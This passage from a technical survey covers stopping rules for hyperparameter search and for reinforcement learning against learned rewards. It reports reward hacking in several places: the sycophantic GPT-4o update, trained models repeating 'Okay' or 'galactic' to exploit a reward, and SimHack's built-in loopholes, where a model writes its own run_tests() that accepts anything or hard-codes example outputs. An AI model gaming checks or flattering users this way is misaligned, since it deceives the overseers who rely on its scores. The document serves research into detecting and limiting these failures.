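Under Wilson's rule, the developer chooses ε and δ, and the search stops when, according to the surrogate, the incumbent scores within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. To estimate this probability, the program draws many random functions from the surrogate, each describing one way the score might depend on the settings. It then finds the optimum of each function and calculates the fraction of functions on which the incumbent scores within ε of that optimum.

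With δ = 5%, Wilson assigns half to the surrogate's remaining uncertainty and half to sampling error in this estimate, so the incumbent has to be good enough in at least 97.5% of the draws. The program keeps drawing functions until a confidence interval for this share is entirely above or below 97.5%. Wilson proves that a search using this rule will eventually stop and return a good enough configuration with the promised probability, provided the surrogate is correct and the search would eventually explore the whole space.

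In tests on functions drawn from a known model, the rule succeeded in 96–100% of searches. When the program had to estimate the surrogate's own parameters from the data, as it would in practice, success on similar functions fell to 88% and 92%. The worst result was 64%, on a standard test function with six inputs. In a third of those searches, the surrogate modeled the function as smoother than it was and the search settled on a local optimum. On Wilson's two real tuning tasks, the rule succeeded at least 99% of the time, after a median of 17 and 28 trials, but Wilson warns that both tasks were fairly easy. Wilson recommends keeping a large fixed budget as a backup, in case a poor surrogate prevents the rule from ever stopping the search. *Local Entropy Search over Descent Sequences for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adapts the rule to searches that aim only for the best configuration reachable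 from a given starting point.

*Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee but replaces the random draws with a mathematical bound. Its rule applies to searches that maximize a score by always trying the configuration with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + √β σ, where β sets the width of the confidence interval. If the intervals are valid, no configuration can score above that value, and the chosen configuration scores at least μ − √β σ. The chosen configuration is therefore within 2√β σ of the optimum, apart from a small correction for configurations between grid points. The search stops when the bound on this gap drops below ε.

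Wang and colleagues tightened this bound by about 30%, but it is still conservative. In one of their examples, with four hyperparameters and 20 trials, σ is 0.01 and the new bound is 0.138, down from 0.203. The guarantee requires that the function being optimized is a draw from the surrogate's Gaussian process, and their experiments show how much the guarantee depends on this assumption. Each table entry gives the average number of trials before stopping and, in brackets, the share of searches that came close enough to the optimum or, for the last two tasks, reached a target validation error. The guaranteed share was 95%.

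| Task | Wang and colleagues | Wilson's rule | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 6 settings, correct surrogate | 483 (100%) | 14 (96%) | 512 (100%) |
| Simulated, 6 settings, estimated surrogate | 124 (72%) | 8 (20%) | 512 (100%) |
| Tuning a random forest | 57 (78%) | 15 (62%) | 128 (94%) |
| Tuning an image classifier | 33 (76%) | 12 (60%) | 64 (88%) |

With a correct surrogate, the new rule met its stated 95% reliability but saved hardly any trials, while Wilson's rule was nearly as reliable and stopped much sooner. With an estimated surrogate, both rules fell below 95%, so a developer who relied on that figure would have been misled. On the two real tasks, even running the full budget didn't reach 95%, so no stopping rule could have. The new rule was more reliable than Wilson's but used roughly three to four times as many trials.

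### Stopping when trials cost too much

Unlike the rules so far, Xie and colleagues' version of the cost-benefit rule includes the cost of each trial. It builds on *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024), which used Weitzman's reservation prices to choose the next trial but not to decide when to end the search.

Xie and colleagues prove that, on average, their rule does no worse than stopping after the first trial, counting both the remaining regret and the resources used. Several other rules failed to meet even this standard in their experiments. The proof also limits the expected resources used by the whole search. Suppose the first trial takes 100 seconds, the developer values each second at 0.00001 in accuracy, and the surrogate initially predicts that the best configuration will be 0.05 more accurate than the first. The search should then use time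 worth at most 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051 in accuracy on average, or 5,100 seconds. A developer who has a time limit but no exchange rate between time and accuracy can work backwards from the limit to find a suitable rate.

The proof again assumes that the surrogate models the problem correctly. In practice, Xie and colleagues ignore any signal to stop during the first 20 trials, when the surrogate changes a lot with each new result. They tested the rule on the 35 datasets of LCBench, measuring the test error of the configuration with the best validation score. It ranked in the top three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the acquisition function and the exchange rate. But on two of three image datasets in another benchmark, patience with k = 5 balanced error and compute better.

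Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, combine cost with the idea behind successive halving. In freeze-thaw optimization, the program can pause the training of one configuration, work on others and return to it later. It predicts how each learning curve will continue and then spends one more epoch on the most promising configuration. The developer's preferences enter through a utility function such as

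U = best accuracy so far − α × (epochs used / total budget).

With α = 0.25 and a budget of 300 epochs, an accuracy of 0.80 after 60 epochs has a utility of 0.75. If accuracy rises to 0.82 after 120 epochs, utility falls to 0.72, so the extra 60 epochs are not worth running. Developers who cannot name a value for α can compare pairs of outcomes instead. Lee and colleagues found that about 30 comparisons were enough to recover α, provided the utility function had one of a few standard shapes.

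The search stops when utility falls too far below its highest value so far, measured as a share of the range of utilities the search could produce. The allowed fall depends on the predicted chance that more training will raise utility again. If that chance is 50%, the search stops after a fall of more than 20% of the range, and it stops sooner if the chance is lower. In tests on PD1 with α = 0.25, this adaptive threshold left utility an average of 1.7% of the range below the best achievable, compared with 8.5% for a fixed threshold. The method often missed the best stopping point when the penalty for more training was weak. It comes with no guarantee, and it can only choose from a finite list of configurations.

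### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees of Wilson and of Wang and colleagues apply to the score that the search optimizes, which in hyperparameter tuning is normally the validation score. If the surrogate is right, they show at most that the incumbent's validation score is close to the best available. Suppose a search stops within 0.01 of the lowest validation error, and validation error can differ from true error by up to 0.02. By Makarova and colleagues' inequality, the incumbent's true error could still be 0.05 above the best possible. Even the configuration with the best validation score may do worse on new data than an earlier incumbent.

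Makarova and colleagues' rule accounts for the difference between validation and true error only to the extent that it comes from limited data. If the validation examples differ systematically from those the model will receive in use, all ten folds share the resulting error, so the variation between folds does not reveal it.

A surrogate can't correct for an unlucky validation set either. If the program scores every configuration on the same examples, a configuration that happens to suit them will score well every time, as will similar configurations, and the surrogate can't distinguish this advantage from a real improvement.

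### Reducing overtuning without stopping earlier

One remedy is to draw a new random split between training and validation data for each configuration. Nagler and colleagues show that this can help, even though the configurations are no longer compared on the same examples. With one fixed split, an unlucky set of validation examples can make all the configurations near the true optimum look bad at once. With reshuffling, their errors are more independent, so at least one of them is likely to get an accurate or overly favorable score. If 20% of the data is used for validation, reshuffling reduces the correlation between the errors of two configurations to a fifth of what it was.

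Reshuffling can also do harm. When a fixed split shifts the errors of all configurations by about the same amount, their ranking stays correct, and reshuffling only adds noise. In Nagler and colleagues' simulations, reshuffling helped when many configurations were almost equally good and their errors were not strongly correlated. It makes almost no difference with cross-validation, which already uses every example for validation. In their experiments on real data, a single reshuffled split often did as well as five-fold cross-validation, which requires training five models per configuration.

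Schneider and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Across all conditions, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common, but with a single split and ROC AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones), it reduced both the odds and the size of overtuning by about a quarter. In that setting, it also made the winning validation score overstate performance by more, even though the winning configuration was better. Someone who uses reshuffling should therefore not report that score as an estimate of performance.

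Repeated cross-validation is the more dependable remedy. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by about 40% compared with a single split, but this approach requires training 25 models per configuration instead of one. That is often practical for small datasets and fast models, and it is probably a better use of computing time than trying 25 times as many configurations.

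Developers can also have the program return the configuration with the best score predicted by the surrogate (its posterior mean) instead of the one with the best observed score. Suppose one configuration has a validation error of 0.140 while its close neighbors are all around 0.165, and another has 0.148 with neighbors around 0.150. The surrogate will treat much of the first result as luck and may predict a lower error for the second. This method requires no extra training. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque (2018), covering 118 datasets, in which selection by posterior mean improved results further when combined with reshuffling. In the same study, setting aside examples only for choosing the final configuration made results worse because it left less data for the search.

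## Optimizing a language model against a learned reward

The validation score in a hyperparameter search is unreliable mainly because it comes from a limited number of examples. When developers train a language model to give answers that people like, the score usually comes from a second model, which also makes systematic mistakes. The harder developers optimize against that score, the more the answers depend on those mistakes. Researchers have measured this effect closely enough to fit formulas for when it starts to do harm.

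### Reward models and best-of-n sampling

A reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

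If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If it is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely.

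Best-of-n sampling is simpler and doesn't change the language model's weights. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the program returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization.

To put both methods on one scale, researchers use the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. For each answer, they take the logarithm of its probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model, and they average this over the optimized model's answers. If every answer is e (about 2.7) times as likely as before, the KL divergence is 1 nat. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

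KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

This formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a model can give just two answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are very unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is typical of long answers.

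### The overoptimization curve

Measuring how answer quality changes during optimization takes many human judgments, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its output, the gold reward, as a stand-in for what people want. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold model, marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward.

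The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One test question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers by proxy reward was a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward follows a smooth curve when averaged over many questions, but not on a single question like this one.

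Gao and colleagues described the average with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting model. Then

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly the proxy's mistakes pull it down. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, for instance, the reward model may keep giving higher rewards for length long after extra length has stopped helping.

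The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which puts the peak at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
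|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Going from 16 samples to 147 takes nine times the computing and adds only 0.10, so a developer who takes the computing into account would stop well before the peak. Overshooting to 1,000 samples loses only 0.05.

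The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats. If a developer underestimates β as 0.4, the formula puts the peak at 20.1 nats, and a run that continues that far ends with a gain of 1.12 instead of the 1.36 at the true peak. With best-of-n, the same mistake moves the predicted peak only from 1 nat to 1.6.

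Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very early in training, since it implies an infinite slope at d = 0.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. The constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size, so a developer could in principle measure them on small reward models and predict the peak for a large one. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; below that, the reward models were barely better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but four times as many new comparisons did.

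Gao and colleagues optimized language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger model gained less because it started with a higher gold reward. Two model sizes are weak evidence, but the result goes against the natural guess that a more capable model would exploit a flawed reward sooner.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a KL penalty from the reward worked like early stopping. The gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, and a stronger penalty made the model stop moving at a shorter distance. At the same distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer can limit a run with either the penalty or the number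 of steps, but has to find the right distance another way.

A KL budget that suits one optimization method is a poor guide to the right budget for another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in gold reward. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows with log n. KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to quality. A harmless new habit of phrasing increases the divergence without increasing the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter a model's behavior substantially within a small budget. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

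These results come from one set of prompts and a gold reward that is itself a model. The experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

### Training on the comparisons directly

Some methods need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. The change in an answer's log-probability acts as an implicit reward.

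Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones.

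For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose constraint peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Overfitting to repeated examples can't explain this early peak, because the model had not seen any example twice. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

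Here the size of the language model did matter. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. This probably differs from Gao and colleagues' result because in DPO the language model also takes the place of the reward model, so making it larger improves both.

The training loss and the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranks correctly are easy to compute during such a run, but neither is a good guide to when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither had a clear relationship with the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the data, which cover a tiny part of all possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison that favors the first over the second and one that favors the second over the first. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. A model that splits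 its probability evenly between them meets this condition, but so can a model that almost always gives the third answer, which the data don't cover.

### A KL budget that depends on the data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

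√(min{log M, K}).

Once K exceeds about log M, a larger budget brings no further gain, and only more data would help.

The proof uses a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The starting model chooses without regard to reward. The optimized model may use the comparisons but can move at most K nats away. Aouad and colleagues show that its average gain is at most

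σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two separate limits. One comes from the budget. Under the starting model, the reward of the chosen response is an ordinary normal draw, so very high rewards are rare, and making them common requires a large change in probabilities. A standard inequality about KL divergence gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

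The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and choosing any other response gains nothing on average because the data contain no information about it. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N), so even a perfect ranking of the compared responses would gain at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

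Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly attainable by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and ranks those responses completely. Choosing the best relevant one gives a gain that depends on log(p√M) instead of log(pM). For large datasets, this gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well once M is large enough.

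They recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). If M is 100,000 and p is 0.01, log(pM) is 6.9 nats, and doubling the data adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats. For best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, that increase allows n to double. A developer is unlikely to know p, but the increase is the same for any p, so the rule is most useful to someone who has already found a good budget for one dataset and wants to adjust it for a larger one. Even then, 0.7 nats is somewhat generous, because the attainable gain in the proof corresponds to only half that increase.

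The returns to more data are small. In this example, doubling the number of comparisons raises the bound on the gain by about 5%. Doubling the gain would require four times the KL budget and about 10¹⁴ comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained ten versions of the smallest proxy, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each version, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted formulas with two free constants to these peaks. The formula using √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

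The experiments therefore rule out steady growth with M or √M, but barely distinguish log M from its square root, because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the whole range. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%). With clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better for both larger proxies. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed pool of answers. Real gold rewards were not normally distributed for the four prompts they examined, so the formula seems to hold even when the data depart somewhat from the theory.

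These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on setting the budget still rests mainly on the theory. The theory also predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues observed a fall. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and over-optimizing it does no damage on average. A trained reward model has flaws beyond a lack of data, so exceeding the budget is riskier in practice than the bound suggests. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences and actually training the language model to future work.

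### Stopping without a gold reward

Developers can't observe the gold reward in real training, so they save checkpoints and score them on a measure that doesn't come from the reward model, such as an outside benchmark.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model against a learned reward, once as a mental health counselor and once as a writer of short stories. The reward kept rising in both 200-step runs, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

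Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward during training. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 recent answers with their rewards, looked for patterns that seemed to earn undeserved reward, and could write a new penalty for one of them. A judge model then subtracted 0.5 from an answer's reward for each penalty that applied.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
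|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

A perfect stopping rule applied to the uncorrected reward would have returned the versions that scored 3.69 and 58.9. Even the last checkpoints trained with penalties did better than that, so here improving the proxy helped more than stopping at the right time. The benchmark scores also come from language models, and the main judge for counseling was the same model that wrote the penalties. Two other judges gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from that overlap.

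Retraining the reward model was less effective. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the habits they had found, and started again. The benchmark score still rose and fell, mostly because of new habits. Retraining raised the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons from 78.5% to 78.6%, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons gave little indication of how either model would hold up under optimization.

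Retraining the reward model repeatedly on fresh comparisons during the run may work better. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the distance d into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gain if α and β stay the same. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, but going from nine to ten adds only 0.11βd. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from successive rounds of retraining.

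An automatic stopping rule can also use outside scores. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run when an evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. This rule resembles Prechelt's UP criterion, but uses an outside evaluation instead of the validation error. The paper tests it on a simulated computing platform where 60% of the reinforcement learning runs overoptimized and the rest kept improving.

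| Stopping rule | Overoptimizing runs caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines in evaluation score | 99% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38% | 25% |
| Fixed point, halfway through | 100% | 65% |

The simulated runs followed curves that peaked 55–75% of the way through and then declined, so the test shows that the rule works if real runs have that shape. The rule also depends on frequent evaluation. Checking at intervals of 5% saved 24% of the planned computing, while checking at intervals of 30% saved less than 1% because most runs ended before a second decline could appear.

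Another approach is to monitor directly for signs of reward hacking and stop training when a detector finds them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that this gave a 7-billion-parameter model a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty.

Some developers limit how many training steps use a learned reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that more steps with this reward might lead to reward hacking. For mathematics and programming, the company avoided learned rewards and used rules, such as checking the final answer or running the code against tests. Baldo and colleagues describe such verifiable rewards as now standard and able to sustain much longer training, but nobody can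 write a similar check for good counseling or a good story.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

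The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

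Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new version. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

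The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, flattery raises both the training reward and the test score. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on those ratings.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not said whether an earlier checkpoint of the same training run would have been acceptable, so we can't tell whether stopping sooner would have prevented the problem or whether the mix of rewards was wrong from the start. The company has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to blocking launches over behavior problems even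 when A/B results look good.

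## Reinforcement learning with a wrong reward: where to halt a run

Reinforcement learning can overoptimize any reward that only approximates the true objective, whether the agent writes answers or moves through a simulated maze. A developer who can't measure the true objective during a run can choose when to halt either by calculating how far the run can go before the true reward could start to fall, or by letting the run continue and watching for signs of reward hacking.

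### Training as a path through a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a geometric explanation of why the true reward can rise at first and fall later. They consider agents with a finite set of states, such as the squares of a grid, and a finite set of actions, such as moving left or right. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its visit frequency for state s and action a is

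η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(state s and action a at time t),

where the discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later steps count less. The policy's expected reward is each visit frequency times the reward for that state and action, added up:

J = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a).

A policy's visit frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Karwowski and colleagues' smallest example has two states and two actions, which gives four deterministic policies and a two-dimensional polytope.

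Because J is a weighted sum, each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. Karwowski and colleagues first remove any part of a reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then use the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction to measure how much the two disagree. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged.

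Training roughly follows the steepest path up the proxy. In the interior of the polytope, the path heads straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises too as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. The path reaches a face when the agent has stopped taking some action in some state, because a visit frequency can't go below zero. From there the path follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, and that direction may lower the true reward.

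The steepest path can hit many faces in turn, and the true reward may start to fall at any of them. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along this path. The path therefore bends further away from the proxy's direction, so the true reward is more likely to fall late in the run.

To see how often this happens, they trained agents in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to get a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies. This gave 30,400 data points, each a combination of environment, proxy and training method. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell.

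Worse proxies led to larger falls and earlier peaks. The number of states made no significant difference, which is some reason to expect the same effect in larger environments. But the 19.3% figure is of little use for predicting the size of the effect in other settings, because it depends on how Karwowski and colleagues drew the rewards, and real developers don't choose rewards at random.

### A stopping rule with a proof

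Suppose a developer knows that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues' rule continues only while every reward within that angle is still rising. It stops before the first step for which

ΔJ / ‖Δη‖ < ‖R‖ sin θ,

where ΔJ is the step's gain in proxy reward, ‖Δη‖ is the distance that the visit frequencies move, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector. Moving straight in the proxy's direction gains ‖R‖ per unit of distance, so sin θ is the share of that maximum below which the run should stop.

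The condition follows from adding two angles. If the path is at an angle φ to the proxy, the least favorable true reward is on the opposite side of the proxy from the path, at an angle of φ + θ to the path. That reward still rises along the path if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ.

If θ = 30° and the proxy vector has length 1, the threshold is 0.5. In this example, the path through a flat polytope first crosses the interior, then follows an edge at 50° to the proxy, and then another at 70°. The table shows the gain per unit of distance for the proxy and for two possible true rewards, each 30° from the proxy.

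| Part of the path | Proxy | True reward on the unfavorable side | True reward on the favorable side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| First edge | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Second edge | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The rule stops the run at the start of the second edge, where the proxy's gain drops to 0.34. This is the right point if the true reward is on the unfavorable side, but stopping there gives up a large further gain if it is on the favorable side. The developer can't tell which case applies because the proxy's values are the same in both. With θ = 45°, the threshold would be 0.71 and the run would stop before the first edge. With θ = 15°, it would be 0.26 and the run would continue to the end.

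Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. With a training method that lacks this property, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents the true reward from dropping. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward.

### What the guarantee costs

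Stopping early under the rule also lost a lot of true reward. The table shows the losses for one of the two training methods, and the other method gave similar figures.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Stopping early increased the final true reward in some runs, by as much as 62%, but these gains were too rare or too small to offset the losses in other runs. In roughly 80% of cases the true reward never fell, so the rule had no drop to prevent.

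Even when the true reward did fall, stopping early often lost more than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of the fall to the reward lost by stopping, and on that line the rule breaks even when the fall would have been about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. Individual runs varied widely around the line, and small falls were far more common than large ones. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method when avoiding a fall is essential, and on these figures it would be hard to justify elsewhere.

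The developer also needs a value for the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the method and amount of data used to learn the reward, or measuring it directly if there is an expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgment. The cosine of θ works much like a correlation. If the cosine is 0.99, θ is 8° and the run can continue until the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls to 14% of its maximum. If the cosine is 0.9, θ is 26° and the run has to stop when the gain falls to 44% of its maximum.

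Neither method of estimating θ is easy to apply to a language model. Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, and that figure can't be converted into an angle. The angle also depends on the reward in every state, including states that no expert has looked at because the model doesn't reach them until late in training. Underestimating θ can be as bad as having no stopping rule.

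The visit frequencies are another obstacle. In a large environment, the developer has to estimate them from sample runs, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. For a language model that writes long answers, the state is all the text so far, so almost every state is new and most frequencies would be impossible to estimate.

Karwowski and colleagues also outline a way to use the rule without ending the run. When the threshold is reached, the developer gets a better estimate of the true reward, with a smaller θ, and continues training on the improved proxy. They prove that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward if repeated estimates bring θ down to zero. Human judgments will probably never be that accurate, but the rule could still help a developer decide when to collect more of them.

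### Predicting when hacking will take over

A developer who has no estimate of θ can still watch the run. This is most useful if hacking starts partway through, because there is then a good earlier version to go back to. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this on programming problems, using the open language model Qwen3 at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack.

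Deng and colleagues built two loopholes into the training. In one, the prompt describes a function called run_tests() that will check the model's solution but doesn't include the function, so the model can write its own version that accepts anything. In the other, the model can earn full reward by hard-coding the outputs of the example tests shown in the prompt. They detected both with hidden tests. They recorded 325 training runs with 33 recipes, where a recipe is a combination of settings such as the starting model, the order of the problems and the learning rate. The runs took about 9,000 GPU hours.

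How often a model hacked before training poorly predicted when it would reach the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach it. The same starting model could reach it early or late depending on the recipe, and the timing differed even between repeated runs of one recipe.

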